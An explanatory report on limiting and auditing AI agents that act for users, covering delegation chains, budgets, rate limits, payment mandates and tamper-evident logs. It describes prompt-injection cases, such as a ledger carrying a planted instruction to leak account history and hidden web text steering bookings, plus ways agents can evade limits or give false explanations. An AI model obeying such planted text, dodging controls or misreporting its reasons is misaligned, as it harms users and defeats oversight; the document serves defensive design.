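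An agent can pass on all or part of the authority it holds, but never more. The two chains below start from the same grant.

| Step | Valid chain | Invalid chain |
|---|---|---|
| Ana to travel agent | Search, and buy one Lyon–Paris ticket for 4 December, up to 120 euros, until 18:00 | Search, and buy one Lyon–Paris ticket for 4 December, up to 120 euros, until 18:00 |
| Travel agent to fare agent | Search Lyon–Paris trains for 4 December, until 10:00 | Search, and buy one Lyon–Paris ticket for 4 December, up to 150 euros, until 18:00 |
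| Fare agent to timetable agent | Search the same trains on one website, until 09:30 | No valid authority to pass on |

The chain on the right fails because the travel agent tries to grant 150 euros when it has only 120. The chain on the left would also fail if the fare agent authorised the timetable agent to buy a ticket for 100 euros. Ana allowed the travel agent to buy at that price, but the travel agent passed on only permission to search. Each grant therefore has to fit within the one directly before it, not just within Ana's original permission.

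Token exchange can record such a chain by nesting one actor inside another. The token that reaches the timetable website would name Ana as the subject, the timetable agent as the current actor, and the fare agent and travel agent as earlier ones. But RFC 8693 treats the earlier actors as information only and instructs services to base their decisions on the current actor and the token's main fields, such as its scope. The nested names help an investigator afterwards, but any narrowing of permissions has to happen when a server issues each new token.

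This is manageable within one company, because the same server can compare the old scope with the new one. South's white paper finds that OAuth works well within a single trust domain like this but may be inadequate across several. If the fare agent belongs to another firm, the railway has to either trust that firm's server or check every link itself, and checking the links requires a shared vocabulary. A computer can't tell whether "economy, up to 130 dollars" is narrower than "second class, up to 120 euros" unless somebody has defined the classes and an exchange rate.

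The rule also doesn't limit what several grants add up to. If the travel agent gives three helpers 120 euros each, every grant is valid by itself, but together the helpers can spend 360 euros. Preventing that requires a budget, with someone keeping a running total.

A delegation chain has one person at the top, but a shared agent serves several people. Silverlock considers a team assistant where Alice is allowed to see revenue figures and Bob is not. The assistant summarises a discussion using a source that only Alice can open, and then Bob asks about it. A full answer would leak the figures, but limiting the assistant to what both can see would make it much less useful to Alice. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that solves this problem end to end. He cites CI-Work, a benchmark of simulated office tasks in which agents violated privacy rules in 15.8 to 50.9 percent of cases.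 South's white paper likewise found no popular protocol for shared agents.

### One assistant with four clients

A related difficulty arises when an operator serves many people separately. On 5 November 2026 Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the identity credential World ID, proposed Trusted Agent Delegation, a framework for this case. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) bases the framework on the premise that servers see an intermediary and can no longer see the user.

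Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* recounts the proposal's main example, a personal assistant named Ezra who runs errands for four clients. If a client disputes a purchase, the shop can't prove which client authorised it, because it dealt only with Ezra. If a client uses her to guess passwords at a bank, the bank can only ban Ezra, so the other three clients lose access too. An AI agent shared by millions of people creates the same problem on a much larger scale.

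The framework has four levels of user identification, and a site would choose among them according to the risk.

| Level | What the site receives | What the site can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No identifier for the user | Judge only the agent as a whole |
| Session | An identifier for one agent instance during one session | Stop that session without affecting other users |
| Account | A stable identifier from the operator or a third party | Recognise the user on later visits, or block only her |
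| Unique | A third-party identifier that persists everywhere, such as a government ID or World ID | Recognise a person who returns under a new account |

The railway could publish its timetable at the first level, let agents search for seats at the second, and require the third for Ana's bookings. An ordinary ticket probably would not need the fourth level, which the proposal reserves for high-risk actions.

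A site can use the identifiers to build up trust in Ana over several visits, even though her agent looks like any other automated visitor, and to notice users who keep changing identifiers to avoid having a history. The framework also requires operators to act against users whom a site reports for abuse, so that the site doesn't have to block everyone else. Biometric Update compares this to the way email providers deal with spam reports. Cloudflare plans to demand evidence of such controls before it grants an agent or operator verified status. This gives operators some reason to comply, since Cloudflare advises most sites to admit verified agents. A fair version would also need to let Ana contest a false report, especially if a shop reports her simply because she disputed a charge.

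Most of this is still a plan. The four levels are categories, not a message format that a programmer could implement. The partners want to take specific problems to the IETF but have given no dates, and *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the coalition's members are unnamed. The analysis concentrates on agents that run on remote servers and treats those on users' devices separately. Cloudflare's customers can already use one related tool in early access. It flags logins and sign-ups by personal agents and lets a site block a single hashed user ID, a scrambled string that stands for one account. Despite the framework's name, its three parts (identity, reputation and accountability) don't include what Ana has permitted, so the site would still need OAuth or something similar for that.

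Each level gives the user less privacy than the one before. A session identifier disappears when the errand ends. An account identifier lets the railway connect Ana's trips, which it can already do if she has a customer account. But if the operator sends the same identifier to the railway, a pharmacy and a newspaper, those sites can combine their records about her. The operator could avoid this by giving each site a different identifier for Ana, which OpenID Connect already supports. That isn't possible at the "unique" level if the identifier really is the same everywhere. Biometric Update raises this concern about linking people across services. Tools for Humanity, which says that World ID has more than 40 million users, has a commercial interest in sites asking for the highest level.

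Know Your Human, a rival scheme from the fraud-prevention company Sardine, gives merchants identifiers that can include the customer's device fingerprint, IP address, email and phone number, according to The Paypers' *Sardine launches Know Your Human protocol for AI agents*. Merchants have reason to want them, because their fraud systems reject genuine orders that arrive from cloud browsers and card networks accept device and IP data as evidence in disputes. But these identifiers only help to show that Ana was behind the order. A delegation credential with her limit on it could reveal less about her and also show what she authorized the agent to do.

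Rijo quotes Cloudflare's principle that the relationship between users and sites "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". By that principle, Ana's agent should be able to read the public timetable as anonymously as she can.

### How long an approval lasts

Suppose Ana cancels the errand at 09:10. The token in the earlier example expires at 10:00. If the booking service checks only the signature and the expiry time, it will accept the token for another 50 minutes. The same happens if the railway decides at 09:10 that agents may no longer buy tickets.

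Shorter-lived tokens reduce the delay, but the agent has to renew them more often. For an errand that lasts days, such as waiting for a fare to drop, the operator usually holds a second, longer-lived credential called a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. Cancelling the refresh token prevents further renewals but leaves the current access token valid. South's white paper therefore recommends both secure renewal and prompt revocation. If the travel agent has passed authority to a fare agent, Ana's cancellation must also revoke the fare agent's token.

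Microsoft's Conditional Access, part of its Entra identity service, has the same basic limitation. When a user or an agent requests a token, Entra checks the request against the administrators' rules, such as a rule that blocks agents with a high risk rating. By default, the token lasts between 60 and 90 minutes. Microsoft added continuous access evaluation so that services can reject a token before it expires. If an administrator disables an account, Entra notifies participating services, which then refuse that account's tokens. According to Microsoft's documentation, the notice can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. Services that don't participate keep accepting the token until it expires. Microsoft built the feature mainly for people's accounts, and it covers only some software identities.

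A site need not rely on notices if it checks the token with the issuer at every request. Each request then takes longer, and the site stops working for agents whenever the issuer is unreachable. The issuer also learns of each request Ana's agent makes, which is another small loss of privacy.

Silverlock's agent access model also checks every action, for the additional reason that a permission that was harmless at the start of a task can become dangerous because of what the agent has read since. In his example, a finance agent has ten minutes to collect a settlement report from a payment processor, compare it with two ledgers and post a summary. It may also open support cases with the processor. When the agent requests the report, the system withdraws its access to the processor and to support cases before releasing the report to the model. One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction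 to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do this, but the surrounding software blocks it. An ordinary token check would have allowed the request, because the token was still valid and originally included support cases.

Authority in this model can only shrink during a task. Renewing the credential doesn't restore a permission the system has removed, so someone has to authorise a new task if the agent needs it back. Silverlock presents an architecture and a worked example but doesn't measure how often it would stop real attacks. He concedes that a broad policy will also block harmless actions, and that the protection fails if the agent can bypass the software that checks it.

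The railway could use this for its own refund agent, because it controls the software that agent uses to call its tools. It has no such control over Ana's agent and can't know what the agent read on other websites, but it can check each request against what has happened on its own site. For instance, if an agent changed Ana's email address a minute ago, the railway could refuse a purchase until she confirms it.

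### Do people want an agent with limits?

All of these designs assume that somebody chooses sensible limits. Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity doubt that this will be enough. They argue that agents usually ask for broad permissions and get them, and that consumers may prefer an agent with no limits to a restrictive one. Bryan Becker, who wrote Cloudflare's post, expects that if sites don't give well-behaved agents more access, people will use agents that ignore the rules.

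South's white paper predicts that users will face thousands of authorisation requests as agents spread, and will start approving them by reflex. Silverlock compares this to User Account Control in Windows, which asked for confirmation so often that people stopped reading the prompts. Granting broad permission in advance avoids the interruptions but abandons the principle that an agent should have only the access it needs. Many agents also don't seem to identify themselves. Help Net Security's *Arkose Labs expands Agent Trust Manager to govern agent sessions* (2026) cites an Arkose Labs figure that personal agents do so less than 3 percent of the time. Arkose sells software that detects undeclared agents, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

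Surveys, however, suggest that many people are reluctant to trust AI with their card details or identity. In a poll of 2,026 American adults by the fraud-prevention firm SEON, reported by Biometric Update, 68 percent used an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week, but half were uncomfortable letting one use their card details. The identity company Signicat found that only 15 percent of 4,050 European consumers would trust AI to use their digital identity. People who say this may still press "Allow" when they want a ticket, but their answers suggest that they grant broad permissions partly because of the choices the software offers. Someone who can only choose between letting an agent view her account and letting it make changes may allow changes because she has no way to set a 120-euro limit.

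The objection also overlooks the limits that sites and employers can set. The railway can refuse to let any agent change account details, however much authority Ana grants, and an employer can do the same for its staff. In Silverlock's model, administrators approve a template for each type of task, so nobody has to choose permissions for every run. But these limits bind only agents that the site recognises. An unrestricted agent that logs in with Ana's password and behaves enough like her will escape them, so the objection is most convincing for agents that run in people's own browsers.

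For those agents, the railway probably has to make delegation more attractive than impersonation. Descope describes an agent that finds a flight overnight, holds the fare and sends the traveller a request showing the airline, times and total, which she can approve on her phone in the morning. If the railway held fares only for agents with delegated access, Ana would have a reason to choose one even if she never thought about permissions.

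## How is a budget set, and what does it limit?

Ana's delegation credential sets a spending limit of 120 euros for her agent. The limit has an effect only if some system tracks what the agent has spent and can refuse a payment that would exceed the limit. An instruction in the agent's prompt can't guarantee either.

An agent can use up other things besides money, and a different party can stop it in each case.

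| Budget | Example for Ana's errand | Who can enforce it | What that party misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 120 euros in total | The card issuer, the wallet, or the service that holds her card details | Payments made by another method |
| Requests | 20 at once, then 2 per second | The site, or a network company in front of it | Requests to other sites, or under another identity |
| Computation | One dollar's worth of AI model use | The operator, or a site for work on its own servers | Work on anyone else's servers |
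| Consequential actions | One booking, no cancellations | The site where the action takes effect | The same action on another site |

Ana's bank can decline a 400-euro payment, but it can't tell that the agent has searched for fares 5,000 times. The railway can count the searches but doesn't know what else Ana's card has paid for. The operator can follow the whole errand, but its own software may be at fault, and no site can confirm its totals. So several parties usually need their own budgets.

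Request counts are also a poor measure of computation. The railway can serve its timetable from a stored copy, while a fare search has to query the reservation system. A site can allow for this by counting a search as, say, five requests.

### How a rate limit works

Sites commonly limit requests with a method called a token bucket. The site keeps a counter for each visitor, which starts at a capacity *b*. Each request uses one unit, and a request that finds the counter at zero has to wait or fails. The site adds *r* units per second but never lets the counter rise above *b*. (Engineers call these units tokens, but they have nothing to do with access tokens.)

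In any period of *t* seconds, a visitor can use at most the *b* units that were there at the start plus the *rt* units that the site adds:

```
requests in t seconds  ≤  b + rt
```

With *b* = 20 and *r* = 2 per second, at most 20 + 2 × 60 = 140 requests can pass in one minute. The capacity lets Ana's agent open fifteen fares at once, and the refill rate limits the load it can sustain. In any two seconds, the token bucket lets through at most 20 + 2 × 2 = 24 requests. A simpler counter that allowed 140 requests per clock minute and then reset would let an agent send 280 within two seconds, half just before the reset and half just after.

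An operator with *n* identities gets *n* buckets, so its limit is *n*(*b* + *rt*). The 5,000 visits that Cloudflare's chief executive expects from a shopping agent would take about 41 minutes with one identity. With 36 identities, the operator could make them all in one minute, since 36 × 140 = 5,040. If each identity needs only a new domain, the operator could buy 36 domains for perhaps a hundred euros. Halving *b* and *r* would force it to buy 36 more, but would also make Ana's honest agent wait twice as long.

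The railway could put all unknown visitors under one shared limit. That would protect its servers but not Ana, whose agent would compete with 36 false visitors for the same capacity. The railway would do better to attach each bucket to something hard to copy, such as a customer account with a verified card, or to an anonymous token from an issuer that limits how many it gives out.

### Keeping the running total

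To enforce a budget, a site needs a record of earlier requests, which it doesn't need to check a signature. In *Agent Control Protocol*, Fernandez (2026) tested two checks on 500 requests for financial transfers, each acceptable by itself. The check that scored every request separately approved all 500. The other, which used the same scoring but also kept a history, approved two, began escalating requests after three actions, and refused them after eleven.

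The first result is true almost by definition, since a check that keeps no history cannot enforce a total. The second result doesn't show that the refusals were right, because a payroll agent with 500 salaries to pay might have hit the same limit.

Which operations the system counts together also matters. In an earlier version of the protocol, an agent's frequent harmless operations raised its risk score for unrelated, more valuable ones, which the system then wrongly refused. Fernandez fixed this by counting separately for each combination of agent, type of action and resource. The likely drawback is that an agent can spread its requests over many resources and get a new count for each.

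Separate counts for each agent also allow a Sybil attack. When several agents sent similar requests to one resource, each got exactly two approvals, so *N* agents got 2*N*. Fernandez presents this as a success because the agents gained nothing by coordinating. But if a site can't tell 250 real customers from one operator with 250 agents, that operator could get all 500 transfers approved.

Keeping a history also takes time. In Fernandez's tests, throughput fell from 920,000 requests per second to 470 when the system storing the history took five milliseconds to respond. A large site therefore has a reason to count requests separately in each data centre, but an agent that can reach five data centres may then get five allowances.

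Even an accurate total can fail to prevent overspending if two agents read it at the same moment. Suppose Ana sets aside another 100 euros for her weekend in Paris, and her agent has one sub-agent book the hotel and another buy the theatre tickets.

| Step | Check, then spend | Reserve, then spend |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel agent wants 80 euros | Reads a balance of 100 | Reserves 80, leaving 20 |
| Theatre agent wants 80 euros | Reads a balance of 100 | Gets a refusal |
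| Hotel agent pays | Total spent: 80 | Total spent: 80 |
| Theatre agent pays | Total spent: 160 | No payment |

The system has to check the balance and make the reservation in a single step that no other request can interrupt. Otherwise two reservations could conflict as the two payments did. If the room turns out to cost 74 euros, the system records 74 and releases the other 6. Dakota, a payments company, applies the same principle to scheduled payments, subtracting them from the remaining budget before they go out. It also reports separate limits for each payee and for the agent as a whole.

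Lost replies are harder to handle. Suppose the railway takes Ana's payment but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, Ana may pay for two tickets. If the system assumes the payment failed and adds the amount back to her budget, it may allow that second purchase.

*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system for company agents that treats an approval as a single-use allowance. A trusted service signs a permission for one exact action, and a gateway that the agent can't control marks the allowance as used before passing the action on. In one test, 6,560 simultaneous attempts to use 82 allowances produced exactly one success per allowance. In another, the target system made the requested change and then returned an error. The gateway recorded the outcome as unknown, kept the allowance marked as used, and refused a second attempt with a new request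 number.

This would keep Ana from ending up with a second ticket. But if the first payment never went through, she would have no ticket and no allowance until someone found out what had happened. He and Yu ran their tests on one computer with a simulated target and no AI model, so they verified the logic but not how reliably it would work in a real company.

Their design also doesn't coordinate separate allowances. They describe a service that needs two of its three servers, and two agents that each have permission to take a different server offline. The service keeps running if one agent does this, but goes down if both do. Similarly, the hotel and theatre agents could each stay within their own allowance but together spend too much, so they still need a shared balance.

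### Ana's ticket under a signed mandate

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, turns a spending limit into a signed document that payment companies can check. According to PPC Land, version 0.2, released on 28 April 2026, added support for purchases made while the user is away. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of an agent that buys two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than 1,000 dollars.

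For Ana's errand, the agent would draft two documents, called mandates. Without the technical fields, they might look like this:

```
OPEN CHECKOUT MANDATE
Merchant:   railway.example
Items:      one second-class ticket, Lyon to Paris,
            4 December: train A, train B or train C
Quantity:   1

OPEN PAYMENT MANDATE
Payee:      railway.example
Amount:     no more than 120.00 EUR
Valid for:  the checkout mandate above

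Both:       usable only with the travel agent's key,
            until 1 December 2026, 18:00 UTC
```

The mandates are "open" because the agent hasn't yet chosen a train. Ana reads them on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen controlled by ordinary software rather than a language model, and approves them, for example with her fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs them.

Later the agent finds a seat on train B for 118 euros. The railway signs a checkout document with the train and the price. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this purchase, each containing a fingerprint of the railway's document, and sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, the service that holds Ana's card details. The provider checks the payee, the amount and the signatures, and returns a payment credential for this one purchase. The railway checks that the ticket is among those Ana allowed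 and then requests the money. Her bank can still refuse the payment. According to PayPal, the card issuer uses its normal risk models, with the mandate as additional information.

If the only seat costs 125 euros, the credential provider must reject the payment. If the railway can't tell whether a ticket meets Ana's conditions, it can return an error that requires her to return and approve the purchase herself. At the end, the agent receives signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

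The standard constraints do not include a travel date, so Ana's "Friday" has to become a list of specific tickets unless the railway and the other parties agree on a new type of constraint.

AP2 also has separate limits for each payment and for the total. The 120-euro line above is an "amount range", which restricts a single payment. If Ana wanted a ticket every week, she would need AP2's "budget" constraint, which requires a running total. Someone has to keep that total, and if her mandate allowed two cards from different providers, each provider might know only its own share of the spending.

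The rule against using one mandate twice is weaker than it should be. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* warns that the shopping agent is a potential attacker and requires others to verify its mandates with ordinary, predictable code. Yet it tells the agent not to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, and a compromised agent could ignore that instruction. So a careful credential provider would keep its own list of used mandates.

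The documentation is unclear about units. It defines the amount range in whole cents but gives 100.50 as an example, and 1000.00 as an example of a total budget. A developer who read Ana's limit of 12000 cents as 12,000 euros would raise it a hundredfold.

Google has given the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. Google says in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the transfer should keep AP2 independent of any one platform. The alliance's working groups are continuing to standardise it. The current version does not cover passing a mandate from one agent to another.

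### What the card networks offer so far

Mastercard and Visa are building their own schemes. Mastercard introduced Agent Pay for Machines in June 2026. With it, a business gives its agents credentials and decides what they may buy and how much they may spend. The limits are enforced at the point of payment, which is a good place to do it because the agent can't complete a purchase without going through that step.

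The evidence so far comes from demonstrations. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports on a pilot in Singapore in which an agent bought digital services within a company's limits, and on a live consumer transaction in which an agent bought a cup of coffee. These purchases show that a permitted payment can go through, but not how well the limits work when an agent or a thief tries to exceed them. Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, told investors that the volume of agent payments was growing every week but was not yet significant, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*.

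A simpler way to limit card spending is for the issuer to create a one-time card number that works for up to 120 euros, so a thief who steals it can't take more than that. Mastercard doesn't support this method for agents. It wants merchants to use network tokens, which replace the card number and, under Agent Pay, come with a check that the buyer authorised the agent. The token gives the bank and the merchant more information than a one-time number does. Mastercard also has a commercial reason to prefer tokens. It has told analysts that new uses by agents create room for pricing.

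Visa is at a similar stage. On 18 November it extended its Agentic Ready programme to merchants and the companies that process their payments. More than 140 participants are testing whether existing systems can recognise and process an agent's purchase.

Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, warns that without common standards the industry could end up with incompatible payment models, each with its own rules and security. That would also weaken Ana's budget, because a limit recorded in one scheme doesn't restrict payments through another.

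### Paying by the request

Cards work for a 118-euro ticket but not for a one-cent charge, because the fixed card fees would exceed the charge. The x402 protocol handles small charges as part of an ordinary web request. It is named after status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved long ago and few sites used.

Suppose Ana's agent wants to know whether the fare is likely to fall, and a data service sells price histories for one cent each.

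1. The agent requests the history as it would any web page.
2. The service replies with code 402, the price, the accepted currency and an address for the payment.
3. The agent's wallet software compares the price with its limits and signs an authorisation for one cent, with an expiry time and a number that works only once.
4. The agent repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
5. The service, or a payment firm working for it, verifies the authorisation, collects the money and sends the history.

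The currency is usually a stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer ties its value to the dollar. The single-use number prevents the service from collecting twice with the same authorisation. Ana can't ask her bank to reverse a stablecoin transfer, so she depends more on a limit that applies before the payment is made. An ordinary x402 payment covers only one charge, so the wallet has to enforce any limit on total spending.

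Cloudflare plans to offer such a wallet. *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, by Papper, describes a main wallet for the account holder and "virtual wallets" for agents. The holder can set an allowance, a list of approved sellers and a maximum for each transaction. A company could give every employee 100 dollars a week for AI model use and require a person's approval for anything more. Papper argues that a cap gives an agent more freedom, because its owner can let it try dozens of services unsupervised if it can lose only 10 dollars. The cap also limits the loss if someone steals the secret key that operates the virtual wallet.

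The spending limits and the seller list are optional, however (Fortune, 2026), and an owner who skips them has only the wallet's balance as a limit. The wallets were not yet working in August, when customers could reserve a name but not send, receive or hold money (Cloudflare, 2026). Cloudflare also has a closed beta for sellers, in which companies including Stocktwits and Ceramic.ai charge agents through its payment gateway.

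Prices can also replace rate limits. Galilee and colleagues imagine a nonprofit data provider that blocks visitors who exceed their allowance but lets them pay to continue. A per-request charge has an advantage over a free quota because an operator gains nothing by splitting its requests among several identities. Five thousand requests at one cent each cost 50 dollars whether they come from one identity or 36.

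World, the Tools for Humanity project that includes World ID, argues that small payments may not deter determined attackers, who are willing to pay to run large numbers of bots, according to the Czech magazine Computertrends. World's AgentKit builds on x402 but adds proof that an agent acts for a unique person who has had their iris scanned. A site could use that proof to give each person a single allowance, however many agents they run.

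The argument is strong for scarce goods. Suppose a ticket tout makes 1,000 booking attempts at one cent each and gets one concert ticket, which he resells for a profit of 80 euros before those charges. The attempts cost him 10 euros, so he continues. At ten cents each they would cost 100 euros and he would stop, but Ana's agent would then pay 20 euros for 200 honest searches. The argument is weaker for bulk copying, where a page may be worth less than a cent to the copier and even a tiny charge can make the work unprofitable.

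A quota per person also has weaknesses. The tout could pay other people to lend him their identities, and the quota could block a company's travel manager who may have a good reason to book for 300 colleagues. The quota also depends on people enrolling, and World admits that it is difficult to persuade them to have their irises scanned.

### How the law limits trading machines

Stock markets had a similar problem before AI agents. Some brokers let customers' computers send orders to an exchange under the brokers' names without checking the orders first. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this practice with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule.

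The rule requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. A broker's systems must block any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital limit set in advance. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they seem to be duplicates. The broker must control these checks itself rather than leave them to the customer whose orders they restrict. AP2, by contrast, leaves enforcement of its rule against double use to the agent.

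Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, was subject to the rule when its order-routing system failed on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's October 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new software on its order-routing servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a signal that had once switched that function on, so orders arriving that morning activated the old function.

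The old function split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A counter had originally stopped it once the customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 and hadn't retested the function. The server therefore kept sending orders regardless of how much it had already bought or sold.

Knight's system sent millions of orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. Those millions of orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion in shares it hadn't meant to buy and owed about $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million on these positions and later paid a $12 million penalty to the SEC.

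Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, employees removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of 2 million dollars, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to any system that could block orders. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed 2 million dollars in about a second.

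Checking each order separately would have helped little, because many of the orders were unremarkable on their own. Knight needed a running total connected to a control that could stop the next order without waiting for a person. An agent's wallet or credential provider could fill the broker's role for purchases. But a broker can lose its licence and stands between its customer and the exchange, whereas Ana's agent may be able to choose among several ways to pay.

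### What an agent can still do within its limits

With a working cap, Ana can calculate the most that could be spent, and she needs to do so for the whole period. A limit of 100 dollars a week allows 5,200 dollars a year, and ten agents that each have that limit can spend 52,000. If people routinely approve requests for more, spending can exceed these figures.

A purchase can be under the cap and still be wrong. The cap would allow a 118-euro ticket for the wrong day, or a 118-euro fare when the same seat is available elsewhere for 70 euros. When He and Yu tested a similar failure by giving their system a deliberately lax policy, the system approved a harmful action, issued a valid permission and carried the action out exactly once.

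An attacker who knows a limit can also plan around it. In another of Fernandez's experiments, an adversary who knew the scoring formula kept every request within the rules, and the rate at which the system's limits took effect fell to zero, but a separate monitor detected the change in the pattern.

The most serious gap is that an agent can do harm while spending almost nothing. If the railway lets visitors hold a seat for fifteen minutes without paying, an agent could hold 140 seats in the first minute without exceeding its rate limit or spending any money. The railway can prevent this by counting held seats instead of requests. But a single request could change the email address on Ana's account to one that a thief controls. The thief could then reset her password, so the only safe budget for that action is zero until Ana confirms it herself.

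## What must an audit record contain to be useful?

Suppose an agent changes the email address on Ana's account, and she notices a week later. The railway has to find out which program sent the request, whom it was acting for and why the booking service accepted it. By then the agent's session is over, and the people involved may disagree about what happened. An audit record is useful if an outsider can reconstruct the action from it without relying on what those people say.

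That takes eight fields. For Ana's ticket, the railway might write:

```
AUDIT RECORD 58114                    railway.example
Time:       1 December 2026, 09:24:07 UTC
Agent:      travel agent, instance 58c2, version 4.1
Operator:   agents.operator.example (signature valid)
Principal:  customer 7731
Authority:  delegation credential of 1 December,
            4 December only, limit 120 euros;
            not cancelled at 09:24:06
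Request:    buy one second-class ticket, Lyon to Paris,
            Friday 4 December, train B, 118 euros
Decision:   allowed by the booking service, rule 12
Result:     ticket K7Q2M issued, 118 euros charged
```

The authority field is the most useful one in a dispute. Suppose the agent had bought a ticket for Saturday. If the credential covered only Friday, the railway should have refused, and the decision field shows that the railway's check failed. If the credential covered both days, the investigator has to ask the operator for Ana's original instructions. If the credential covered only Saturday, Ana approved the wrong day, although the operator's software may have filled in the date for her.

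The decision and the result need separate fields because an approved purchase can still fail. They may also need separate entries. In Fernandez's protocol, the system writes a signed entry after it approves an action but before the action happens, so that entry can't contain the result. The railway should also record refusals, since a run of refused requests may be the earliest sign that something is wrong with an agent.

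It also matters who made the decision. *External Admission Boundary for Pre-Execution AI Action Control* (B., 2026), an independent researcher's draft with no official standing, points out that a signed record of approval proves only that somebody recorded an approval. If the agent's own software could have issued the approval, or gone ahead without it, the record is not evidence of outside control, however strong its cryptography. The investigator therefore needs to know whether the agent could have bought the ticket if the booking service had refused or failed to answer.

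### If the record names only Ana

An ordinary sales log would record only "customer 7731 bought ticket K7Q2M for 118 euros". The railway could not tell from that whether Ana or an agent made the purchase, so she might be blamed for an agent's mistake or blame an agent for her own. The log would also omit the 120-euro limit, so nobody could check whether the purchase was within it.

Leaving the agent and its version out of the record does more harm when a fault affects many customers. If version 4.1 of the travel agent confuses Friday with Saturday, 300 people may end up with the wrong ticket. If the records include the agent and its version, the railway can find all 300 purchases with one search and block that version, instead of handling 300 complaints that appear unrelated.

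Many organisations create this gap in their own systems by running agents on shared API keys or, as Otsuka and colleagues also report, on credentials inherited from human staff.

### Who should write the record

Four parties could keep a record of Ana's purchase, and each has access to different facts.

| Written by | What it can cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its instructions, what it read, the steps it took and its stated reasons | A confused or hijacked agent may write a false account |
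| The operator | Ana's instructions and the agent's dealings with every site | The operator may be at fault, and it controls the log |
| The site | The request as it arrived, the check and the result | Nothing from before the request, and the site may also be at fault |
| An independent service | Whatever passes through it or others send to it | Gaps wherever others send nothing, and one more holder of Ana's data |

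The railway's log is better evidence of the purchase than anything the agent writes, because ordinary software that the agent can't alter produces the log from the request the railway received. People can also question an agent built on a language model, although Fernandez writes that an autonomous agent can only be audited. The agent will answer fluently, but the model generates its explanation in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation matches whatever produced the choice.

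Suppose a travel website contains hidden text that tells agents to book Saturday trains. Ana's agent later explains that it chose Saturday because the fare was lower. That explanation can be wrong even if the fare was lower, because the hidden text may have caused the choice. An attacker who has taken control of the agent can also dictate its explanation.

However, the railway's log doesn't show why the agent acted as it did. To find out, an investigator should ask the operator for the material that the model received, including Ana's instructions, the pages it opened and the replies from its tools. The hidden text would be in that material. The agent's stated reasons can help the investigator decide where to look, but a claims department shouldn't base a refund decision on them.

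### Detecting a changed record

Both the railway and the operator may want to tidy up their logs once a dispute starts. A hash chain makes this detectable. A hash function, H, turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to construct other data that matches a given fingerprint. For each new record, the railway computes

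```
h(i) = H( h(i-1), record i )
```

where h(0) is a fixed starting value. Each fingerprint therefore depends on its own record and on the fingerprint before it. In this example of three records, the fingerprints are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Original | Fingerprint | After tampering | Recomputed fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent searches for trains | 7c1e | Agent searches for trains | 7c1e |
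| 2 | Agent requests a Friday ticket | 4b90 | Agent requests a Saturday ticket | e2d7 |
| 3 | Railway issues ticket K7Q2M | 93fa | Railway issues ticket K7Q2M | 05c8 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain finds that the second fingerprint no longer matches the stored one. The third doesn't match either, even though record 3 is unchanged, because h(3) is computed partly from h(2). If a million more records followed, none of their fingerprints would match.

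If someone deletes record 3, records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain that ends in 4b90, so an auditor who sees only those two can't tell that a third existed. A forger who controls the whole log can also change record 2, recompute every later fingerprint and replace the stored ones.

To prevent both, the railway has to send its latest fingerprint to someone else. If it sent 93fa to an outside auditor at 09:30, the shortened chain and the forged chain would both end in the wrong value. The auditor can hold the fingerprint without seeing Ana's booking. If the railway does this once an hour, it could still rewrite up to an hour of records unnoticed, so the interval should be shorter for payments than for timetable searches.

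A hash chain can't reveal a record that was false from the start or one that the railway never wrote.

### Receipts on both sides

Signed receipts give the other party some protection against missing and false records. The operator signs the purchase request, including a digest of its body, and the railway keeps the signed request. The railway then signs a receipt containing a fingerprint of the request, the railway's decision, the result and the time. It sends the receipt to the operator, which passes a copy to Ana.

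The railway can't later claim that the agent asked for Saturday, because it would need a Saturday request signed by the operator. The operator can't claim that the railway refused the purchase, and if the railway deletes its entry, Ana still has the receipt. Signed receipts need no new institution, and payment schemes such as AP2 already use them.

However, one side has to send the last message, and that message can be lost. If the railway charges Ana and the connection drops before the receipt arrives, the operator can ask again using the same request number. But if the railway doesn't reply, the operator can't prove that the railway ever accepted the request.

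Signatures become hard to check once the operator removes the matching public key from its directory. A railway that expects a dispute in two years has to save the key, along with evidence that the operator's domain published it on the day of the purchase.

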